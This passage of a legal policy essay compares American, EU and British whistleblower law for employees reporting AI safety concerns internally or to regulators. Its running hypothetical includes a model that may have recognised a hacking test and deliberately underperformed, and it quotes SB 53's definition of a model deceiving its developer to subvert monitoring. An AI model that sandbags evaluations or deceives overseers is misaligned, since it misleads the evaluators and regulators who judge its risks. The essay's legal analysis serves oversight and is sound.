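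An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does protect internal reports of this kind, but an employee has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, which Somers hadn't done. Dodd-Frank lets employees go directly to court, gives them years to do so, and doubles their back pay. Sarbanes-Oxley also mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities and their contractors, so someone at a privately held developer who reported only to Compliance might not be able to use either Act.

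Suppose two employees tell Compliance on Monday that their company has misled investors about its safety tests. One of them also writes to the SEC that morning. On Friday the company fires both for complaining to Compliance. Only the one who wrote to the SEC can sue under Dodd-Frank, and on the Court's reading she can do so even though the company fired her for the internal report.

The federal government had objected that auditors and lawyers sometimes have to report inside a company before they go to the SEC, and would have no Dodd-Frank protection in the meantime. The Court replied that the Act would protect them as soon as they also gave their information to the SEC. Anyone with a securities concern therefore has a good reason to write to the SEC before speaking to a manager, or at least on the same day. Rule 21F-17 prevents a company that wants to hear concerns first from solving this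 with a stricter reporting rule. The company can promise not to retaliate against people who report internally, but an employee may reasonably prefer the protection of a statute that provides double back pay.

### The federal bills

In May 2025, Grassley and five other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would remove this advantage for reports about AI. It would protect employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or a member or committee of Congress. People who report to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, would have the same remedies, including double back pay. The bill doesn't require either route to come first, and no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights it creates. A company could keep an internal-first rule in its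 handbook but couldn't use it to punish a report that the bill protects.

Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest of the current proposals, mainly because it isn't limited to breaches of law. They describe it as protecting people who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but the bill's wording is slightly narrower and covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to one. An employer could argue that it hadn't failed to respond to a danger that nobody had reported to it. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that there had been a failure, but a cautious lawyer might still advise her to tell the company first. If the sponsors want employees to be free to choose where to report, they could protect reports of the danger itself.

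The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had introduced nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A third proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, would also give some protection to both internal and outside reports. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

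### The engineer in California and New York

The table shows whether the engineer's employer could punish her for breaking each kind of rule. The California column covers reports of a suspected breach of law, and the New York column covers cases where no exception to the notice condition applies.

| Rule | Securities concern, to the SEC | California, to the attorney general | New York, to a public body |
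|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion requirement | No | No | Only until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem |
| Simple internal-first rule | Probably not | Almost certainly not | Yes, if she has told no supervisor |
| Duty to notify | Probably not | Unclear, but risky for the company | Yes, if she has told no supervisor |
| Internal-first preference | No penalty to enforce | No penalty to enforce | No penalty in the policy, but she may lose the law's protection |

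A New York company can tell staff that they are welcome to report internally first but don't have to. An employee who then reports outside without first reporting internally could lose her protection under section 740. She would then depend on the company's own promise not to retaliate.

In California, the engineer can write to the attorney general now about the missing hacking test. The gap in the release records probably gives her reasonable cause, even if the results turn up later. She doesn't have to be a covered employee if the promise to run the test is in the framework SB 53 requires. If the promise appears only in a voluntary document, she may have no violation to report. She would then have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger, and she can infer very little about what the model can do from a missing result.

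Her suspicion about the odd logs is harder to fit into SB 53, but might qualify. The Act's critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception. If the company discovered that the model was hiding its abilities and didn't tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, any employee could report that failure. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a low score that one engineer finds suspicious probably doesn't.

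In New York, she should email her manager before she writes to the state. Until the RAISE Act takes effect, the missing test may not break any New York law, although she could argue that section 740's reference to "state" statutes includes California's. If that argument failed, she would need to reasonably believe that there was a substantial and specific danger. The company's reasonable opportunity to correct the problem might be short, perhaps a few days if it has to run the test from scratch. If her manager had approved the release knowing that nobody had run the test, and had made it clear that nobody would, she could write to the state at once.

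## How European Union and British law order the routes

The European Union came close to adopting a rule much like New York's. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed protecting most employees who went to an authority only if they had reported internally first. The law the EU passed the following year protects them whether or not they have told their employer. British law doesn't require employees to report internally before going to a regulator either, but they need firmer grounds for an outside report than for an internal one.

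### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) dealt with breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, financial services and data protection. A directive sets standards that each member state then has to write into its own law. Under this one, an employee who wrote to an authority would generally qualify for protection only if she had first reported internally and the company had taken no appropriate action within a reasonable time, which could be as long as three months. She could skip the internal report if:

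- the company had no channel open to her, or she couldn't reasonably be expected to know about it;
- she was a contractor, shareholder or other outsider, for whom the company's channel was optional;
- the subject of the report made it unreasonable to expect her to use an internal channel;
- she had reasonable grounds to believe that an internal report could jeopardise an authority's investigation;
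- another EU law entitled her to go straight to an authority.

This was stricter than a simple internal-first rule, because she had to tell the company and then wait for it to act. But the wait had a limit, so the rule was looser than a full exhaustion requirement.

The Commission gave two reasons: an internal report would reach the people who could resolve a risk early and effectively, and it would prevent "unjustified reputational damages from public disclosures". The second reason supports making people try another route before going to a newspaper, but it is a much weaker reason to make them wait before writing to a regulator, which can investigate a mistaken report without publishing it.

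The rule was also hard to reconcile with the proposal's aim of getting more people to report. The Commission cited a survey in which 81% of Europeans said they hadn't reported corruption they had experienced or witnessed. It attributed much of this to fear of retaliation, and an employee who fears retaliation may not report at all if she has to tell her employer first.

### How the rule fell

The Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate laws, kept the internal-first rule when it agreed its position in January 2019. Lawyers' organisations also favoured this approach, according to *Council Adopts Negotiating Position on Whistleblower Directive* (Wahl, 2019).

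But the Council changed the exceptions. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament that opposed the rule, complained in *Whistleblower protection around the corner as EU governments agree on their position* (2019) that the Council had made the scheme stricter. The Council had removed the exception based on a report's subject matter, but it had added one for people with reasonable grounds to believe they faced a high risk of retaliation or that the company was unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. Greens/EFA counted this addition as a further restriction, though it looks wider than the Commission's exception for jeopardised investigations, which it incorporated.

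The Parliament wanted to let people choose between reporting to the company and reporting to an authority. It reasoned that the person reporting is best placed to choose the route, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report on the proposal (2019). The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, also favoured a free choice, according to its *Strengthening whistleblower protection at EU level*. But one member of the Parliament proposed wording under which people "should generally respect the hierarchy of reporting channels", as Parltrack's *82 Amendments of Geoffroy DIDIER related to 2018/0106(COD)* shows.

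The Council's exceptions were wide, but the two sides still differed on who bore the risk of a wrong judgment. Suppose an engineer believed that Compliance would suppress her report and went straight to a regulator. Under the Council's text, she might have had to persuade a court, perhaps after losing her job, that her belief was reasonable, while the Parliament's text wouldn't have required her to explain her choice.

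In February 2019, 81 organisations, including trade unions, journalists' associations and Transparency International, made a similar point in an open letter. *Making whistleblowing work for Europe* (whistleblowerprotection.eu, 2019), which contains the letter, calls the exceptions "risky and uncertain". The signatories argued that regulators need information from insiders to do their jobs, and that employers take internal reports more seriously when staff can also report elsewhere. They saw no evidence that protecting outside reports stops people from going to their employer first, but they offered no evidence that it doesn't, so their argument mainly shifts the burden of proof.

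The signatories also feared that the law would not protect people who told their manager, instead of using the company's official channel, before going to an authority. The Commission's draft was unclear on this point. It defined internal reporting as providing information "within" an organisation, which would seem to include a conversation with a manager, but it measured the company's time to respond by the rules for official channels. An employee could have lost months of protection in a dispute over whether talking to her manager counted as internal reporting.

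Another article from the same campaign, *The European Council must ensure EU delivers on its promise to whistleblowers*, compared the three-month wait to legislating an obstruction of justice. A company that knew about a report could use the time to prepare its defence or, if dishonest, to remove evidence. The exception for jeopardised investigations would have helped only an employee who foresaw this. Belgium and Bulgaria also openly opposed the rule, according to whistleblowerprotection.eu's *Change the whistleblower protection directive*.

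The order of reports was still the main political dispute on 6 March, when the member states' ambassadors gave their negotiators more flexibility, according to the Council of the European Union's revised progress report (2019). As a result, the Council dropped its conditions for going to an authority. A negotiating table from that month, published by the German freedom-of-information site FragDenStaat (2019), marks each one "Not maintained". The negotiators settled the remaining issues on 11 March. They were trying to finish before the European elections in May, which may have made the governments more willing to concede.

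The Council of the European Union's note on the final compromise (2019) kept the Commission's two reasons but used them to justify encouraging, rather than requiring, internal reports. People who went directly to an authority would keep their protection. The European Parliament's *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law* (2019) records that the Parliament approved the text in April by 591 votes to 29, with 33 abstentions.

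### How the Directive works

Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, lets people report to an authority after reporting internally "or by directly reporting through external reporting channels".

Article 7 of the Directive requires member states to encourage people to use internal channels first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. The article creates no duty for employees, and it leaves the person reporting to judge the risk of retaliation.

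A company can therefore prefer that staff report internally first, but it can't enforce that preference as a rule against a report that the Directive protects. According to Parltrack's summary, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights in the Directive. Disciplining someone for making a protected report without first going to Compliance would be retaliation, even if the staff handbook required that step.

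The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach that the Directive covers. The same test applies to internal reports and reports to an authority. A reasonable suspicion can meet this test even if it turns out to be wrong.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and tell staff how to reach the authorities. Article 9 gives the company seven days to acknowledge a report. It has up to three months to give feedback, counted from the acknowledgement or, if it sent none, from the end of the seven days. Article 11 also gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report, unless the person reporting asks them not to or an acknowledgement might reveal that person's identity. The authorities have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

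Feedback means telling the person who reported a concern what action the recipient of the report has taken or plans to take, and why. A company could meet its feedback deadline by writing that it intends to run a missing test next quarter. A company breaks the rules if it doesn't reply in time, but the deadlines don't guarantee that anyone will fix the problem.

Member states had until December 2021 to adopt the rules, and most were late. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reports that all 27 now have laws but that none fully complies. The European Economic and Social Committee gathered evidence in five countries and found uncertainty about procedures and delays in handling cases. An employee who is legally free to choose an outside authority can still wait a long time for it to handle her case.

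### Breaches of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, extends the Directive to cover reports of infringements of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had announced that date when it launched its reporting tool, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Some earlier reports may also have been protected. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Karl Koch of AIWI, who thinks the Directive's existing coverage of product safety might include some concerns about AI.

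The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in late July 2026, doesn't appear to have changed the August date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main effects, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The postponement still matters indirectly, because the Directive covers reports about breaches, and nobody can breach a duty that doesn't yet apply. Someone who makes software for screening job applicants may find that her company has done none of the risk management the AI Act will require. Many of those duties now start in December 2027, so until then she may have nothing to report under the Act.

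The engineer with the missing hacking test is better off. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 but not these duties. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU's whole market or society. A model that is unusually good at hacking could pose such a risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026.

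Some member states may be slow to extend their whistleblower laws to the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an information site about the Act. An employee in one of those countries might have to argue in court that the protection already applied to her.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened a channel for insiders in November 2025. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that they can stay anonymous and use a secure inbox, so officials can ask an engineer which release records to look at without learning who she is.

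The European AI Office's whistleblower tool covers general-purpose models and the AI systems that the office supervises directly. A report about a bank's credit-scoring software would normally go to a national authority. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* distinguishes the whistleblower tool from the channel for complaints.

The office accepts some reports that the Directive doesn't cover. AIWI notes that the office invites reports about possible violations of the AI Act and about anything else that might threaten people's health, their basic rights or the public's trust. The engineer could therefore report her suspicion that a model deliberately underperformed on a test. But if her report didn't concern a breach of EU law, the Directive wouldn't protect her, and she would have to rely on the office to keep her identity secret.

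AIWI also points out that protection from retaliation depends on the worker having a contract governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool to report a model sold in Europe, but if her employer identifies and dismisses her, she would probably have to seek a remedy under American law.

### The British scheme

British law orders the routes differently. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998 and later, protects a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, and attempts to conceal any of these.

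A worker who tells her employer, or tells a lawyer in order to get legal advice, does not have to meet any further condition.

A worker can also report to a prescribed person, which is a body or official named in a government order that lists the subjects each one covers. The Information Commissioner, for example, covers data protection. The worker must reasonably believe that her report falls within the recipient's subjects and that the information and any allegation in it are "substantially true". She doesn't have to tell her employer first.

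She must meet further conditions to disclose to almost anyone else, including a journalist, and in ordinary cases the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The same conditions apply to disclosures to a government body that isn't on the list, however expert it is.

The Act forbids none of these reports, but it makes protection harder to obtain the further the information travels from the employer. A cautious worker therefore has reason to report internally first. If she has only part of the evidence, she can safely take it to her manager, who may supply the rest. If she takes the same evidence to a regulator, her employer can argue that she didn't reasonably believe the allegation. An earlier report to the employer can also help her meet the conditions for wider disclosure.

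As in the EU, a company can encourage staff to raise concerns internally first but can't enforce this as a rule. Any term in an agreement is void to the extent that it tries to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and the employer may not punish her for making one, even if she goes to a regulator before telling the company.

The Act sets no deadline for employers or prescribed persons to reply, and it places no general duty on companies to have an internal channel. Most prescribed persons must publish a yearly summary of the reports they received, but this is little help to someone waiting for a reply to her own report.

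### The engineer in Paris and London

Suppose the engineer notices the missing test results on Monday 1 February 2027. The table shows the latest dates for a response under each scheme. The dates are based on the Directive's deadlines, which national laws may adjust slightly, and apply only if there is no exception under the 2018 proposal.

| | 2018 proposal | 2019 Directive | British Act |
|---|---|---|---|
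| She can write to an authority with protection | From 1 May, if the company uses all its time and takes no appropriate action | From 1 February | From 1 February, if a prescribed person covers the matter and she reasonably believes her report is substantially true |
| Company acknowledges an internal report | No deadline | 8 February | No deadline |
| Company gives feedback | 1 May | 8 May | No deadline |
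| Authority gives feedback, if she writes as early as she can | 1 August, or 1 November in justified cases | Early May, or early August in justified cases | No deadline |

The Commission's original rule could have delayed the authority's answer by three months. That is a long time when customers are already using the model and the testing team could run the evaluation in an afternoon. Even the final deadlines are slow in such a case.

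France introduced an internal-first rule in 2016 and replaced it with a free choice of routes in 2022, when it implemented the EU Whistleblower Directive. An employee in Paris can therefore report a concern to her manager and the AI Office at the same time. If her manager then shows that her suspicion was mistaken, she can send the AI Office a correction, and she keeps her protection if the suspicion was reasonable when she reported it.

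In London, the law readily covers the email to her manager. The missing results tend to show that the company has broken a legal obligation, and the British Act counts obligations under foreign law. A breach of California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act would therefore qualify, even though Britain has no equivalent law.

The letter to an authority is harder. She knows the results aren't in the release records, but they may be filed under the model's working name. If she writes that the company skipped the test, she makes an allegation she may not yet believe. She would be safer writing only that she can't find the results and explaining why this worries her. She also needs a prescribed person whose remit covers the problem, and Britain has no general AI regulator. The Health and Safety Executive takes reports of some dangers to the public from work activities, but a model's hacking ability is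 far from its usual work. She might do better to give her manager a few days first.

### Dangers that break no law

The two schemes also differ on her other worry, that the model may have hidden its abilities, but in the opposite way. The Directive covers breaches of EU law and conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, so it does not cover a danger that involves neither.

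The AI Act's broad duties reduce this gap for the largest models. If the company learned that a model had probably recognised its hacking test as a test, but kept relying on the low score, the engineer could argue that the company had failed to evaluate the model properly. That argument is weak while only she has read the logs, but it becomes stronger if she tells her managers and they do nothing. Her internal report could therefore help create the breach that she would then be free to report outside.

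Member states can also protect more than the Directive requires. French law covers threats to the general interest, and Irish law covers actions that endanger health or safety, as OpenAI's appendix for EU staff notes. In Paris, the engineer could probably report the logs without identifying any breach.

British law protects reports about danger even if nobody has broken a rule. A worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Tribunals have read "likely" here to mean more probable than not, so a small chance of a catastrophe may not be enough. She could argue that releasing a dangerous model already endangers people, even if nobody ever uses it in an attack, but it's uncertain whether a tribunal would accept this.

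Whether the Act protects her also depends on the kind of harm she reports. A warning that the model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers concerns health and safety, but a warning that it could only help someone empty bank accounts may not. If it doesn't, the Act wouldn't protect even her email to her manager unless she could point to a crime or a broken legal obligation.

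## Whether internal-first rules get problems fixed sooner

The law often lets the engineer choose where to report the missing hacking test, but emailing her manager would ordinarily get it run soonest. The manager can find the results or have the test run that afternoon, and if the score is alarming, the company can take the model down the same evening. A lawyer in the attorney general's office would have to learn what a hacking evaluation is, write to the company and wait for a reply, which the same manager would probably help draft.

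An internal-first rule is meant to have every employee take this quick route. Whether it works depends on how often managers act like this one, and on whether people who must report internally do so or stay silent.

### The case for telling the company first

OpenAI writes that resolving safety concerns can be "a high context endeavor", a reason for reporting internally first that applies particularly to AI. A low score on a hacking test might mean that the model is harmless, but it might also mean that the testers gave it poor tools or that it held back. Telling which requires knowing how the team set up the test and how earlier versions scored. The engineer's colleagues already know this, but an official would have to ask for it piece by piece and might not know what to ask for.

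Mistaken reports also do less harm when they are made internally. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that internal reports can correct misunderstandings without the financial and reputational risks of public disclosure. If the engineer is wrong about the missing test, her manager loses ten minutes dealing with her email.

Regulators benefit too if companies deal with the weaker reports themselves. When it issued its whistleblower rules, the SEC (2011) expected about 30,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year. It accepted that a company can sometimes separate sound claims from frivolous ones better than the agency, especially when the matter requires detailed knowledge of the company and its compliance programme works well. An agency with only a few AI specialists could fall behind with far fewer than 30,000 reports a year.

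Orly Lobel (2009) writes in *The Lawyer's Role in a Contemporary Democracy, Promoting the Rule of Law* that regulators increasingly rely on companies to find and correct their own violations, and reserve traditional penalties for those that fail. SB 53 works partly like this, since developers write their own frameworks and the state can penalise developers who don't follow them. Lobel, a law professor writing mainly about lawyers who discover wrongdoing, thinks reports to supervisors or boards suit such a system best because they let the company keep the investigation local and build trust among its staff. They also suit most employees, who tend to prefer internal channels because the consequences are often less harsh.

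Lobel prefers internal reporting first, but she would let employees go outside first if an internal report would probably lead to concealment or retaliation. She thinks these failures are common at companies where the ordinary management chain is the only channel, because the people who receive the reports aren't independent enough. Katyal quotes her as arguing elsewhere that if the internal process doesn't respond, "it becomes reasonable for an employee to step outside the organization". Her position is close to New York's law, which gives employers a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem and allows exceptions, and far from a requirement that employees exhaust internal channels before going outside.

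### Where the case is weaker

The quick route depends on a manager who is willing to act. If the engineer's manager approved the release, or thinks the test is a formality, he may not answer her email. The company can stop a deployment the same day, but the engineer can't, and Compliance usually can't either.

OpenAI's procedures show that the timing of a company's response can be uncertain. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and, unless there are extenuating circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. It gives no timeframes for safety concerns, which may be more urgent.

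Context also matters less when the concern is about the judgment of the people who have that context. The team that ran the hacking test knows more than anyone about the odd logs, and it decided to accept the low score. When someone at OpenAI escalates a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts consider whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with sufficient information. If so, the review can end there. This helps an employee who doesn't realise that senior people have already considered her point, but it does much less for one who believes that the right people had all the facts and still chose recklessly. The policy lets the reviewers decide whether to refer such a case to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

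The arguments about misunderstandings and overloaded regulators are stronger. If her manager replies that nobody ran the test and nobody will, the engineer can attach his answer to her letter, and the attorney general's staff will have much less to work out. But she needs to wait only a few days for that answer, not until the end of an investigation.

The arguments for an internal-first rule show that an employee should normally tell the company, but not that the company should stop her from telling anyone else. If she writes to her manager and the attorney general on Monday morning, her manager can still have the test run by that evening. The rule gets a problem fixed sooner only when it changes the behaviour of someone who would otherwise have told an outsider and not the company. Some of these people misjudge their managers, who would have answered quickly. Others avoid internal channels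 because they have good reason to fear them, and the rule may silence them.

A defender of the rule could reply that the order of reporting affects how a company responds. Lobel reports that supporters of self-regulation think adversarial relations make companies less willing to share information. If the attorney general already has a letter about the missing test, the company's lawyers might want to approve every email about it, and an afternoon's work could take two weeks. This seems plausible and is probably the best argument for giving the company a short head start. But a manager who would have ignored the engineer's email might act on it quickly once he knows the state has a copy.

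### The SEC's decision in 2011

The SEC had to weigh most of these arguments when it set up its award programme. Congress had told the agency to pay people whose original information led to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, and to give them between 10% and 30% of the money. The SEC asked whether it should require an internal report as a condition of an award. It received more than 240 individual letters and about 1,300 form letters on its proposed rules.

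Many companies wanted the condition. They argued that it would let them correct violations early and report themselves to the agency, and that it would protect the compliance systems they had already paid for. They expected that without it, the prospect of a large award would draw reports away from those systems, a prediction shared by a group that included Google and Microsoft. The companies thought they would then learn about violations later, spend more on defending themselves against unfounded complaints, and miss problems unrelated to securities law. None of them gave the SEC an estimate of how many reports they would lose or what the loss would cost.

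Some companies and law firms went further and wanted the ban on retaliation to exempt discipline for failing to follow an employer's internal reporting requirements.

Advocacy groups and lawyers for whistleblowers opposed the condition. They said it would expose people to retaliation, keep some of them quiet and remove a reason for companies to improve their internal channels. Senator Grassley, who wrote to OpenAI about its contracts 13 years later, told the agency that requiring an internal report would conflict with the law Congress had passed.

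The SEC refused to make whistleblower awards depend on an internal report. Its main argument was that, without awards, some people would report to their company anyway, and a requirement would make little difference to them. Others would say nothing, often because they feared retaliation, unless an award made the risk worth taking. The SEC believed that some people in this second group would report to the agency for an award but would never tell their employer. If the award depended on an internal report, they would stay silent, and the company would be no better informed.

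The SEC didn't estimate the size of this group. It relied on academic work about the fear of retaliation and on letters from people who had dealt with whistleblowers. Losing even a modest number of reports could be harmful, though, because employees find a lot of wrongdoing that formal checks miss. According to figures Katyal cites, employee tips led to the initial detection of nearly 40% of fraud cases, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management reviews.

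Another reason was that the agency sometimes needed to know about a fraud before the people responsible learned of the investigation, because they might destroy documents or pressure witnesses. An anonymous hotline also wouldn't always protect the person reporting. If only three people have seen a document, a report about it narrows the search to those three. The engineer has the same problem if few people have access to the release records.

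The SEC also considered two looser conditions. One would have had people report to the company and the agency at the same time. The other would have had them write to the SEC and then tell the company within a set period, unless the agency excused them. Excusing people would have let officials protect anyone in danger, but the SEC thought it would have only a few weeks to judge each company's honesty and each person's risk, and that it couldn't do so reliably. It also expected many people to stay silent because they wouldn't know in advance whether it would excuse them.

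The SEC commissioners adopted the whistleblower rules by three votes to two. WilmerHale's *SEC Approves Sweeping Whistleblower Bounty Regime* reports that both dissenters, Kathleen Casey and Troy Paredes, objected that the rules did not require internal reporting. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the agency, defended the decision, saying that the whistleblower "is in the best position to know which route is best to pursue".

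The SEC said that its staff would, in appropriate cases, continue to contact a company about a complaint, describe the allegations and let the company investigate and report back. Before doing so, the staff might consider how senior the suspects were and what the SEC knew about the company's culture and compliance programme. A report to a regulator can therefore still reach the colleagues who have the context, and they will know that the regulator expects an answer.

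### The 120-day rule

The SEC gives people a financial incentive to report internally but doesn't require it. Taking part in a company's internal reporting system can increase a person's award, and interfering with that system can reduce it. People can also get credit for what their company discovers. Suppose the engineer's employer has told investors that it runs a hacking test on every model. She tells Compliance and the SEC that one test is missing, and Compliance finds that 12 are missing and tells the SEC. If this leads to a successful case, the SEC will treat her as the source of all the information the company gave it.

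The third incentive is the 120-day rule. If a person reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the date of the internal report as the date they reported to it. This makes them less likely to lose an award because someone else reached the agency while they waited.

If the engineer writes to Compliance on 1 March and to the SEC by 29 June, the SEC will treat her as having reported on 1 March. She will count as the first to report even if a colleague sends the agency the same information on 1 April and prompts an investigation, provided that her information was specific and credible enough to have made its staff open one. Her colleague could still receive an award, but only if his information contributed significantly to the case.

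The SEC first proposed 90 days. Commenters said companies needed longer to investigate, and some asked for 180 days or more. The agency settled on 120 because it also wanted to hear about violations quickly. The rule doesn't require anyone to wait, so the engineer could write to the SEC on 2 March, or on the same day as her email to Compliance. It also doesn't give the company 120 days to act.

The SEC was stricter with directors, officers, auditors and compliance staff who learn about violations through their work. They generally can't receive an award for that information until 120 days after they have reported it to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor. If the recipient already knows, the 120 days run from the day the person seeking the award received the information. The wait doesn't apply if there is a reasonable basis to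 believe that a report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. This is close to an internal-first rule, although it restricts only awards. The SEC wanted these people to stop violations as part of their jobs, rather than save up information about them for a later award.

A developer can't simply copy the 120-day rule into its concern policy, because the rule depends on the SEC paying awards and considering who reported first. Where nobody offers an award, an engineer has no reason to protect her reporting date, so her employer would need another way to make an internal report worth the risk.

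### How many people tell their company anyway

When companies predicted that whistleblower awards would draw employees away from internal reporting, their opponents pointed to the False Claims Act. It lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the money recovered, without requiring them to report internally first. One study cited to the SEC found that 89.7% of employees who eventually filed such cases had first reported internally. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found that 18 of 22 insiders in fraud cases against drug companies had first tried to fix the problem internally. Their awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but the prospect of money hadn't led most of them to bypass their employers.

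According to a commonly quoted figure, about three quarters of award recipients in the SEC's whistleblower programme first reported internally. This is good evidence that many people will try their company first even when they are free to go elsewhere and could be paid for doing so, but much weaker evidence about whether internal reporting works.

Suppose two companies each have 100 employees who report a problem internally. The first company fixes 97 of the problems, and the other three employees go to the SEC, along with one colleague who went there directly. The second company fixes only 25, so 75 employees go on to the SEC, and another 25 go there directly. If everyone who contacts the agency receives an award, three quarters of the recipients from each company will have reported internally first, even though the first company's internal channel works far better.

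The figure also leaves out people who never told anyone and those who went to the SEC without success. The award rules probably raise it, because an internal report can give a person a second way to qualify. The figure cannot show whether awards reduced internal reporting, because that would require comparing how often people reported internally before and after the programme began.

Reporting internally first was less common in a different sample. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly selected 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally. By their last report, over 80% were reporting externally.

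Part of the gap may come from the kinds of cases included. Beri and Baker's sample has many government cases, and intelligence was the most common field, whereas the False Claims Act studies looked at people who had brought fraud suits. Beri and Baker also note that their sample contains only successful whistleblowers and favours famous ones. If a company had fixed the problem after one email, the case would probably never have reached a public list. The sampling therefore partly explains the move towards outside recipients, although they note that other research has found the same pattern.

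These figures show where people reported problems, not how long the problems took to fix, so they can't establish that internal reports lead to faster fixes than outside ones.

### Whether an outside route weakens internal channels

The most useful study would compare similar companies before and after their staff gained a way to report concerns outside the company, and count both internal reports and violations. The available research addresses the question less directly.

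Beri and Baker cite a formal economic model by Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur (2009), in which the best whistleblower policy depends on why people report. Someone who wants to clear her conscience may be satisfied once she has told her manager, so a new outside route would hardly affect her. Someone who wants to punish the company would probably go straight to the regulator. Someone who mainly wants an AI model taken down would choose whichever route seemed more likely to work, so her choice would depend on how well the company had handled earlier reports.

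In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 87% of whistleblowers appeared to have some moral motive, while money played a part in 27% of cases. But awards were rarely available, so money might have played a part more often under a programme like the SEC's. Beri and Baker also mention work by Yehonatan Givati (2016) on the best design for reward programmes, but they say we can learn little about whistleblowers' motives from such models. The models are therefore of limited use in predicting what a worried safety researcher would do.

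Yuval Feldman and Lobel surveyed about 2,000 employees to test how legal incentives affect reporting. As Katyal describes the survey, employees imagined that their company was cheating the government on a construction contract by overcharging and supplying too little, at some risk to the public. They then predicted what they and others would do under different incentives. When people found the conduct morally offensive, a duty to report could be enough, and offering money might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. Money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor.

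The survey measured predictions rather than real reports, and it doesn't show whether a reward would move people from internal channels to outside ones. Still, it suggests that an AI regulator might not need to offer large awards to hear about a model that could help someone build a weapon. It might need them more for problems like missing paperwork for a test, which looks trivial if people don't consider what the test would have shown.

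There is better support for the claim that the quality of an internal channel affects whether people use it. Lobel cites research in which employees who saw the internal procedure as fair and effective were more likely to raise their disagreement there than to go outside. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Filiz and Karagöz, which found that organisational support and trust encouraged internal reporting only when the company also had a strong ethical culture. Support and trust alone weren't enough to encourage reports to outside authorities. If these findings carry over to AI companies, a developer that wants to hear about problems first would gain more from handling reports well than from adding an internal-first rule.

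Companies may need some pressure to do that. IZA World of Labor, which reviews economic research for policymakers, notes that companies may hesitate to set up whistleblowing procedures because they fear disruption and a fall in their share price. The SEC expected its rules to supply some of that pressure, since companies would know that staff could report elsewhere if the internal channel was poor. It also cited a 2009 working paper by Robert Bowen and colleagues, which found that companies changed their governance after employees exposed their conduct to outsiders. Better governance on paper doesn't guarantee fewer violations, but the finding suggests that outside reports can lead companies to repair the systems that failed.

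## Confidential information and dangerous technical detail

Companies also want to hear concerns first because reports can contain secrets. When staff published their open letter in June 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had to protect its technology from unauthorised disclosures that could help malicious actors. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, the spokesperson mentioned countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

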